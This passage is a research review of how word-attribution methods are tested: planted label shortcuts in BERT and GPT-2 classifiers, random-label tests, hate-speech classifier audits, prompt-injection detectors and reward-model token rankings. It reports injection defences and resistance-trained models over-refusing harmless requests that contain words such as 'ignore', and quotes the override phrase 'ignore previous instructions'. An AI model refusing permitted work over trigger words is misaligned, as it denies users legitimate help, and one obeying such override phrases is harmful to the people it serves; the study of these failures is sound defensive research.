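To test scoring methods when nobody knows which words a neural network relies on, researchers can train a network to rely on a word they choose. They add the word to the training texts so that it reveals the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check where each method ranks it. They can also train a model on random labels, so that no word deserves a high score.

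*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for such tests by applying four methods to the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment classifier. Gradient length scored the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME scored it lowest, and integrated gradients placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

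According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, planted shortcuts are important because they establish what the model relies on. Asking people which words justify the label would test an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model.

### Planting words that decide the label

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** the made-up token #0 or #1 gives the label.
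- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 gives the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The last two imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", which sentiment classifiers are known to pick up from film reviews. A "3" alone does not indicate a bad review.

The researchers created the planted examples by copying random texts from a real dataset, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the label to match. This made each dataset 20% larger. For the two harder shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the combination.

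They used three datasets: film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. On each, they trained BERT and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time.

Two checks confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every one of these models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Ordinary test accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so it would not have exposed the problem.

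The main measure was precision. If the shortcut has k tokens, precision is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to it. For a two-token shortcut, a method that always finds only one of the tokens gets 50%. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens.

### Which methods found the planted words

Each range in the table covers the three datasets.

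| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% | 37–100% | 50–54% | 51–56% |
| Gradient, average | 41% | 38–45% | 41–44% | 25–59% | 23–48% | 20–60% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% | 100% | 35–76% | 81–92% |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 69–99% | 50–62% | 47–71% | 100% | 71–87% | 71–79% |
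| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% | 100% | 66–85% | 66–85% |

No method was best for both networks. The length of the gradient found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT, but usually only one of each pair in the LSTM. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Success with a single token also didn't reliably predict success with the harder shortcuts. On the LSTM, gradient times input dropped from 100% to 35% on long film reviews when the shortcut needed a second token.

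A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking the gradient's length cut precision by more than half. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study by other researchers, which used averages, found only 12–13% of single-token shortcuts in SST2. Integrated gradients with a mask-token baseline found 71% of these tokens when explaining the class score, but 48% when explaining the probability. LIME's precision on the single token in toxic comments fell from 100% to 67% when it used 100 altered texts instead of 3,000. Increasing the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

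BERT's design probably accounts for some of these failures. Before its first layer, BERT standardises each embedding by subtracting the average of its components and dividing by their spread. Adding the same amount to every component therefore has no effect on the output, so the components of the gradient sum to zero and their average contains only rounding error. Scaling the whole embedding also has almost no effect, and gradient times input measures the effect of this scaling if it uses the complete embedding, including position information. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scale the embedding from zero to full size, and their precision was identical to that of gradient times input in all nine BERT experiments.

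The results for baselines are also hard to generalise. The mask token was usually the best baseline for integrated gradients on BERT, but it did slightly worse than the others in Aghababaei and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa. For LIME on BERT, replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with the mask token, perhaps because fine-tuning uses only the unknown-word token.

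Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to find simple shortcuts in BERT, even though the length has no sign. But each result comes from a single training run, and the experiments cover only two-class classification of English texts.

### Rarer and more natural cues

Made-up tokens that always indicate the right label are an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted actors' names in film reviews. They used one "good" actor for favourable reviews and one "bad" actor for unfavourable ones, replacing the names of other actors of the same gender so that the sentences still read naturally. They trained GPT-2, an early generative language model, to classify two-sentence extracts from the reviews.

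Very few planted examples were enough to mislead the model. With planted names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training extracts, inserting the bad actor into favourable test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the good actor into unfavourable ones reduced it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the extracts, the model misclassified almost every review with the wrong actor. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the extracts, with the expected label 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

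To test the scoring methods, Eshuijs and colleagues put either the bad actor's name or a random name into 1,000 favourable reviews and compared the names' scores. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. A new method, head-based token attribution, identifies the attention heads whose output directly favours one label and traces that output back to the tokens they attend to. It matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another, with one run of the model instead of 3,000. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that they were responsible for much of the shortcut.

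This comparison is easier than reading a word list, because the researchers already knew which name to examine. It shows that a planted name scores higher than a neutral name, but not that the planted name would rank above "boring". The new method could also create misleading entries. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a network may collect information from a whole sentence at its final full stop, so the full stop would appear to be the important token.

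In a smaller experiment, *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) put a label-specific token at the start of 80% of the training texts for two small transformers. The token's share of the attribution scores peaked around the third of five passes through the data. The models' best accuracy on clean texts was only one to four points lower than without the planted token. But Dhayalkar treated the scores as evidence that the models relied on the token, whereas Bastings and colleagues had first checked for reliance in a separate way. The scores came from gradient times input, one of the weakest methods for BERT in the earlier tests.

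Another way to know the right answer in advance is to control every word that differs between the classes. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A classifier had to identify which version a sentence was. Since the rest of the sentence stays essentially the same, only the gendered words should be associated with the label.

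The researchers measured the share of the attribution that fell on those words. In a harder set of sentences, where they changed only the words for the grammatical subject, this share stayed below 25% for most methods. The BERT models still classified 90–99% of these sentences correctly after training. Integrated gradients did best on all the BERT models, but no method matched a simple calculation of the covariance between words and labels. Almost all methods did much better on a small attention network trained only on these sentences, which suggests that BERT's pre-training affected the results.

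GECOBench defines the right answer by association with the label, whereas Bastings and colleagues define it by what the model uses. On one GECOBench sentence, gradient times input gave a high score to "she" for one version of BERT and to "Bella" for another. The name is equally common in all three classes, so its high score counts as an error. But a model might need the name to identify the subject, much as the classifier in the previous section needed "horror" to interpret other words. A method can therefore score low on this benchmark either because it is wrong or because the model uses words that have no association with the label on their own.

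### Training on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, created three sets of 20-token texts and assigned the labels at random, so there was no right answer. One set contained random sequences of "table", "the" and the full stop. Another contained only full stops and commas, and the third contained various punctuation marks in random order, with none repeated within a text. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent version, on 8,000 texts from each set, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance level.

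Six methods each picked the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test texts. A method with no preferences would spread its choices evenly over the 20 positions and the different tokens. Kamp and colleagues measured departures from this pattern with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that don't overlap. For example, if the full stop and one other token are equally common, a method that picks the full stop 60% of the time has a distance of about 0.09 from an even split.

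They used this distance in three measures. The first compares a method's choices across seeds, and a low value means the choices are consistent. The second pools the ten runs and compares the result with an even spread. The third compares a method's pooled choices with those of the other five methods on the same model.

The table gives the distance from an even spread, averaged over the three sets of texts.

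| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

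The plain gradient had the strongest preferences in every column. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the text, and its distance from an even spread reached 0.66. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but tended to rank the full stop above the comma. Overall, ModernBERT had weaker position preferences than BERT but stronger token preferences.

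The preferences varied somewhat between seeds. The average distance between two runs was 0.26 for positions and 0.19 for tokens in BERT, and 0.21 and 0.23 in ModernBERT. A randomisation test showed that these distances were larger than uniformly random choices would produce, so the preferences were not pure noise, but the runs also differed from one another by more than chance. The evidence for shared preferences comes from the pooled results, where differing preferences would have partly cancelled out.

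Some of these preferences may not be errors, because a network trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and its output may really be more sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues accept that their second measure mixes the effects of the model and the method. Differences between methods on the same network are better evidence that the methods add preferences of their own, although some would arise because the methods define importance differently.

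The method that differed most from the others was also furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons of position and four of the six comparisons of tokens. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlier may be less reliable. But the results with planted shortcuts are a reason not to choose methods by majority vote. For ordered pairs in BERT, the length of the gradient was right almost every time, while most other methods missed many of the tokens. A strong cue may outweigh a method's bias toward certain positions or tokens, so that the bias shows only when no token matters.

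A follow-up experiment used real sentences from texts on subjects such as climate change and traffic congestion. BERT and ModernBERT had to decide whether a text described causes and effects. Each text combined three sentences of the same class, and the dataset contained all six orders of each combination, so it should not have favoured any position overall. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98. BERT's explanations still gave more weight to the last sentence, especially for texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's explanations spread the weight more evenly for those texts, but for causal texts the spread ranged from nearly even with LIME to clearly uneven with Partition SHAP.

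The chosen words also varied. For BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate" and "regime". Function words and punctuation were more common in the explanations of texts without causal statements, which have no typical vocabulary. The same could happen in a ranking for any class defined by an absence, such as "not abusive", where stop words may be at the top only because some word has to score highest.

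### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two common measures try to assess faithfulness without a known answer. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being favourable. The probability falls to 60% without "superb" and to 80% with "superb" alone. The first drop, 0.30, is the comprehensiveness of "superb", and the second, 0.10, is its sufficiency. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words lowers the probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

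Kamp and colleagues found that both measures were close to zero for every method on the randomly labelled punctuation. These scores correctly reflected that the models had learned nothing useful, but they did not reveal that the plain gradient had much stronger preferences than the other methods. A sufficiency of zero normally counts as a sign of a faithful explanation.

Comprehensiveness also has the same problem as leave-one-out with words that duplicate each other. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) removed the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from film reviews, and BERT's average confidence in its original prediction was still 78%.

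Their main objection is that both measures depend on how the model treats cut-up texts, which look nothing like real ones. To show this, they trained a second model to distinguish original reviews, the selected words alone, and reviews without those words. The program sent original reviews to the normal classifier, but for cut-up texts it returned whatever confidence would give the best score.

Predictions and explanations for real reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. The score for randomly selected words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score. Nobody would build such a program by accident, but the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on texts with words removed can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on real ones, so a high score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Before the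 manipulation, LIME did score well above random words, though this comparison may favour LIME because it also works by deleting words.

The proposed repairs have drawbacks. Researchers can retrain the model on texts with words removed, but then they are testing a different model. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) offer the option of replacing words with others of the same part of speech. If a word expresses an opinion, the replacement expresses the opposite, so "great" might become "awful". This keeps the text closer to normal language, but it measures the effect of reversing an opinion rather than removing it. An actor's name has no opposite, so the procedure could make opinion words look more important than a name that the model also relies on.

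### Cues that the user does not suspect

The tests so far measure whether a method can find a cue that the researchers planted. Someone auditing a real classifier may not know what to look for. The main experiments on that situation used images, not text.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. Then they compared heat maps from networks that relied on the added cue with heat maps from networks that didn't. A heat map colours the parts of an image with high attribution scores.

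When an image contained a visible tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it, but they often did so for normal networks too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heat maps had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map of the tag when the network relied on it, and 0.76 when it did not. The methods were much worse at revealing a blurred background. When the images contained no cue, the heat maps did not clearly show that the network had a flaw.

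A study with 200 participants had a similar result. People rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who were not warned about possible cues gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3 with each of three types of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have made them more cautious, but they did not clearly reject the classifier. Among the participants who were warned, only one group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. That group saw explanations that measured how much the network depended on concepts someone had named in advance.

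In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) also worked with images. They argued that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures were hard to interpret. In an artificial example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.97 to almost 1.00 on the three measures, close to the scores of ideal heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a separate classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a flawed network.

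For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. Using heat maps from integrated gradients, the new classifier told flawed networks from normal ones correctly 72–83% of the time on one dataset and 99–100% on the other, against 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that contained no cue and came from unaffected classes. People could see nothing unusual in those heat maps, so the maps contained information that people missed. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the same flaw, so this only partly solves the problem of unknown cues.

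These results apply only partly to word rankings. A person looking at heat maps of images without the tag cannot notice it. A class ranking combines many texts, so "football" can appear on the list even if nobody suspected it. The finding about false alarms is more worrying, because Bastings and colleagues tested only models that relied on the planted tokens. A method that gave high scores to any unusual token would have passed their test. Comparing planted actors' names with random ones offers some protection against this mistake, since both are names but only the planted ones are linked to the label.

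### From planted words to real confounds

If a method misses a token that always determines the label, it is a poor choice for finding weaker confounds in the same kind of model. A method that finds the token may still miss real confounds, because their link with the label is often weak, as it is for "film" in Wang and Culotta's reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues studied how names with mixed labels affected the model, but they tested the scoring methods only on names that always had the same label.

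Planted tokens also avoid the problem of shared credit described in the previous section. Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random positions in random texts, so the tokens were unrelated to the surrounding words, unlike "football", which tends to occur with other sporting terms.

More realistic tests make the right answer less certain. When one token determines the label, near-perfect accuracy on the planted texts shows that the model uses it, but when dozens of related words each have a small effect, accuracy can't show how much each one contributes. One compromise would be to plant several names that predict the label to different degrees, measure how much accuracy changes when each name is swapped for a neutral one, and check whether the attribution scores rank the names in the same order.

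A class ranking can also be right when the individual explanations are often wrong. In the single-token test on short reviews, gradient times input put the planted token first in only 29% of BERT's texts. About a sixth of the training texts contained such a token, so in a similar collection it would come first in about 5% of all texts. That could be enough to top a ranking by number of first places if the method's mistakes were scattered over thousands of other words. But if the method wrongly put the full stop first in 6% of texts, the full stop would rank higher. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong token can therefore harm a class ranking more than a larger number of scattered mistakes.

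## Audits of classifiers trained on real text

An audit examines a classifier trained on real text for practical use. Nobody planted a shortcut in it, so the auditor has no known answer to check a list of words against. Auditors usually start with suspicious words and then look for errors those words could explain.

Names of social groups are the best-studied case. Abusive comments often mention such groups, so a model can learn to treat the name itself as abuse. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) found that 14.9% of comments that mentioned an identity group were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others, in data from Civil Comments, a former commenting platform. The paper's classifiers flagged harmless comments as toxic two to three times as often when the comments mentioned a group.

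### Group names and false alarms on news articles

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts as hateful. The researchers fitted a linear model to the TF-IDF values of the words and picked 25 group words from those with the highest weights. The list includes "muslim", "jews", "blacks" and "gay", but also "white", "women" and "religion".

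To test whether these words led to errors, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained them and assumed that the articles were free of hate speech, apart from quotations. The linear model flagged 24.4% of the articles as hateful, and a fine-tuned BERT flagged 22.2%. One text that BERT flagged said that many Africans felt most threatened by ethnic hatred of "black against black".

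The false alarms alone don't prove that the group names were responsible, because news articles differ from Gab posts in many ways and the test had no comparison group of articles without the 25 words. Deleting the names from the training and test texts gives better evidence. It reduced false alarms to about 10% for both models, so the names probably accounted for more than half of them. But the linear model's F1 score on Gab posts also fell, from 59.6% to 53.4%, because group names help identify real hate speech.

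### Training a model to give group names low scores

Kennedy and colleagues wanted BERT to keep using group names in combination with other words, but not by themselves. They measured a name's effect with sampling and occlusion, a variant of leave-one-out. A language model repeatedly rewrites the words around the name, and the score is the average effect of masking the name in these versions:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

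Here s is the class score for "hateful" minus the class score for "not hateful", and x is a text with rewritten words around the name w.

Suppose a classifier adds *a* points for a group name and *b* more points if an insult is next to it. If 5% of the rewritten versions contain such an insult, the name's score is *a* + 0.05*b*. With *a* = −0.1 and *b* = 2, this score is zero, but the name adds 1.9 points when it is next to an insult. Ordinary leave-one-out would give the name a score of 1.9 in a text where it is next to an insult, so a score of zero there would mean the classifier doesn't use the combination.

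During training, the researchers added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the group names in each text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried a simpler penalty on leave-one-out scores.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated most of these experiments in *Reproducibility Report*. In the table, recall is the share of hateful Gab posts that BERT flagged, and false alarms are the share of news articles that it flagged.

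| Version of BERT | Recall, original | F1, original | False alarms, original | Recall, repeat | F1, repeat | False alarms, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.8% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 57.7% | 60.1% | 29.5% |
| Names deleted | 60.1% | 63.4% | 10.2% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 15.7% |
| Leave-one-out penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.7% | 64.1% | 10.6% | 60.3% | 56.5% | 9.8% |
| Sampling penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5% | 16.8% | 66.2% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
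| Sampling penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7% | 9.9% | – | – | – |

In the original experiments, the stronger sampling penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the names did, and the model found nine percentage points more of the hateful posts than it did with the names deleted. This is good evidence that a model can rely less on the names themselves without losing the information they carry in context.

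The reproduction only partly supports this. Purohit and colleagues list the gain in recall over deletion among the claims they could not confirm, because their figures for the sampling penalty were lower than the originals. Yet their own table shows a gain of ten points. The evidence is weaker on false alarms, which remained much more common with the weak sampling penalty than with deletion. They did not test the stronger penalty on Gab, and they had little time for repeated runs.

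The benefit was also smaller on a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Kennedy and colleagues tested the models trained on this dataset on 5,000 news articles containing ten group names. The strong sampling penalty reduced BERT's false alarms from 7.7% to 4.6%, while its F1 score barely changed. In the reproduction, false alarms rose from 8.1% to 9.1%.

The penalty also changed the class ranking. Before it, nine of the 20 words with the highest average scores were slurs, and the other 11 included "jews", "islam", "mosques" and "muslim". Afterwards, "muslim" ranked 1,855 places lower and "islam" 882 lower. The training directly reduced the scores behind these drops, so they are not independent evidence of success. The drops of 260 places for "mosques" and 635 for "muhammad" are more informative, since neither word was on the list of 25. Words such as "poisoned" and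 "infection", which can express dehumanising ideas, moved into the top 20.

Both rankings contain words with no obvious connection to hate speech. "Nihon", "niro" and "nitrous" ranked high before the penalty, perhaps because they begin with the same letters as a racial slur and BERT splits uncommon words into pieces. After the penalty, "stayed" rose by 5,606 places and "alive" by 1,013. The test set had only 1,586 posts, so an uncommon word's average score could depend on one or two of them.

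### Setting a target score

Liu and Avci had already used a similar penalty with integrated gradients. A developer chooses a target t for the attribution score a of certain words, and training adds λ × Σ(a − t)² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Liu and Avci set the target to zero for identity words.

They tested the method on a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. Adding the penalty changed the predicted probability of being toxic from 91.5% to about 14% for "I am gay" and from 8.5% to about 14% for "I am straight". It also raised the F1 score on all test comments from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas replacing every identity word with the same placeholder reduced the score to 0.607.

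The evidence for less bias comes mainly from artificial sentences such as "Being gay is wonderful", with different identity words in the same position. Liu and Avci added up the differences between each word's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, and this total fell from 2.77 to 0.01. On real comments that contained identity words, false alarms fell only from 1.1% to 0.8% of the comments. Those comments had the same biases as the training data, so they may understate the benefit, but the short artificial sentences could easily overstate it.

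Liu and Avci acknowledge that a target of zero can also make a model miss comments that use an identity word as an insult. Sampling and occlusion is less likely to cause this problem because the model can still learn from the word in combination with other words. It also slowed training less, by a factor of about four for Kennedy and colleagues, compared with 30 in Liu and Avci's main experiments.

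Both methods need someone to supply the list of words to penalise. A low score from one attribution method doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using a word, so the tests on news articles and templates are stronger evidence than the scores.

### Harmful-content detection in 2026

Researchers still examine newer moderation models in much the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and explained some of its predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients. The model was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments, but only 316 of them were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 92%. The model flagged 314 comments, of which 118 were labeled non-toxic.

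In the false alarms that Dhara and Sheth examined, SHAP often gave most of the credit to a single swear word or political term. One example was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". Integrated gradients generally spread the credit over more words. In a comment the model correctly classified as harmless, the three highest-scoring tokens were "away", "war" and "to".

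Dhara and Sheth suggest that integrated gradients capture more context but are harder to read. Integrated gradients may instead have given credit to irrelevant words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knew which words the model used. They selected a few examples and did not report how often each pattern occurred. Their study suggests that single trigger words may still be a problem in content moderation, but gives no estimate of how large the problem is.

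### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text intended to make a language model disregard its instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". Developers often put a classifier in front of the model to block such text. But people also use "ignore" in harmless requests, such as asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, argued that these detectors had learned to react to trigger words. As evidence, they first showed the attention weights of a detector called ProtectAIv2 on the question about the code warning. "Ignore" had a very large weight, and the detector wrongly classified the question as an attack. Li and Liu's own detector spread its attention over the question and classified it correctly.

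The picture makes it plausible that "ignore" influenced the output, but it covers only one sentence, and a token with a large attention weight may have no effect on the output. Replacing "ignore" with "disregard" and then with an unrelated verb would have tested the claim more directly.

Li and Liu's test set provides stronger evidence. To find trigger words, they ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and of harmless text, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, then wrote 339 harmless texts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and people checked the results.

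The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector wrongly flagged. The last two columns are for harmless texts from PINT and WildGuard, two collections that Li and Liu did not build around trigger words.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | PINT | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 93% |
| Deepset | 95% | 93% | 96% | 83% | 49% |
| Fmops | 95% | 95% | 94% | 82% | 49% |
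| ProtectAIv2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 3% | 25% |
| LakeraGuard | 10% | 7% | 20% | 1% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 21% | 3% | 16% |
| InjecGuard | 9% | 11% | 19% | 5% | 24% |

Trigger words can't explain all of these serious errors. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged about half or more of the harmless texts in the other two collections. ProtectAIv2 flagged texts with one trigger word about as often as it flagged texts from WildGuard.

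The increase with the number of trigger words is more suggestive, especially for ProtectAIv2 and GPT-4o, but the topics also changed. Of the 113 texts with one trigger word, 58 were everyday questions and 16 were technical questions. Among the texts with three, 19 were everyday questions and 41 were technical. A detector that reacted to technical language could show a similar increase.

To build InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed each token in the vocabulary on its own into a preliminary version of the detector. They treated a token as biased if the detector classified it as an attack. GPT-4o mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing the biased tokens, and the researchers added these texts to the training data and retrained the detector. False alarms on the 339 test texts fell from 36% to 13%.

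This result is consistent with a trigger-word shortcut. But the same language model wrote the added texts and the test texts, using combinations of one to three words in both cases, so the detector might instead have learned to recognise that style as harmless. Adding 1,000 texts by the same language model without the suspicious tokens would have helped separate the two explanations.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words into harmless requests on six subjects. The share that ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged ranged from 27% for Python programming to 82% for travel. Some requests were oddly worded, with phrases such as "once that's obeyed", so the trigger words may not have been the only cause of the errors.

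InjecGuard's reported false-alarm rate was 0.9% for Python and more than 98% for each of the other five subjects. The higher rates should be treated with caution because the detector also misclassified almost all the malicious texts on those subjects, which may mean that the evaluation swapped the detector's two output labels there. If so, its real false-alarm rate was below 2% on all six subjects.

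Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own detectors for three of the subjects. These detectors wrongly flagged at most 2.1% of harmless requests written the same way as the training texts, but about 21% of Li and Liu's texts.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides more direct evidence on this problem. It tested detectors on 600 harmless texts written to resemble attacks and 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test data still flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding harmless texts with suspicious features to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written texts, but many remained on the public prompts, even when more such training texts were added.

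Shire and Kim also found that the overall structure of a text had a large effect, so a list of trigger words would not fully describe these errors. On the public prompts, none of their trained detectors reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, at any decision threshold. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult texts, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms.

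*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer models for detecting unsafe content on Li and Liu's 339 texts. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These models are built to detect more than prompt injections, so their low rates don't show that specialised detectors have improved.

Language models trained to resist injections, rather than protected by a separate detector, can make the same kind of error. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such training methods on 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override". Models trained with StruQ refused about 70% of the texts, regardless of subject. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3–7% of general texts but 45–65% of those that also contained security terms. One refused text was an instruction to "override default timeout values". *Defenses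 Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) likewise found that defences reacted to trigger words, to the topic, and to the position of text in the input.

### Scoring every token with a reward model

Li and Liu's check of single tokens covered a whole vocabulary, but they used it only to create training data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used the same idea to audit ten reward models. A reward model gives a response to a prompt a number, called a reward, that estimates how much people would like it. Developers use these rewards to train chatbots. The reward model itself learns from pairs of responses, and the estimated probability that people prefer response A to response B is

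1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. This is the formula for a two-class classifier, with the difference in rewards as the class score.

The researchers used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This took about 256,000 scores for a model based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one based on Meta's Llama 3. The resulting list includes even rare tokens and needs no formula for combining scores across texts.

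A small Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to the answers "love", "wonder" and "hope". A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest-scoring answers differed even more. Many of the Gemma-based model's were slurs or words for violence, such as "murderers", while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

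Names of minority groups also ranked near the bottom. The Gemma-based model scored "blacks" very low, as the Llama-based model did "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training, which would be the same kind of confound as in hate-speech classifiers.

A group name is an odd answer to the question, so scoring lower than "love" isn't enough to show bias. The researchers also compared the models with votes from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Among about 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked around 203rd in the votes but 6,591st on average for the models. The voters were not a representative sample, but such a large gap is worth investigating.

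In a separate search for longer answers with extreme scores, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing ever and the question about the worst. If the models had simply associated the word with bad things, it would have raised scores on the second question. The models may instead have learned that responses mentioning the group are risky in general.

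The researchers also tested whether common words get higher scores. For the question about the greatest thing, word frequency and score had a statistically significant positive association in eight of the ten models. When they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, this number fell to five.

| Question | Models with the association | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
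| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues conclude that the models overvalue common words. The evidence for this is fairly good on the question about the worst thing, but much weaker on the question about the best thing. Positive words tend to be more common in English, which probably explains part of the original association between how common a word is and how highly the models value it.

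The ten models differed widely, even though all of them performed well for their size on the same benchmark. On the items from the voting website, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.55 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The average correlation with the human votes was 0.29. A confound in one reward model may therefore be absent from another.

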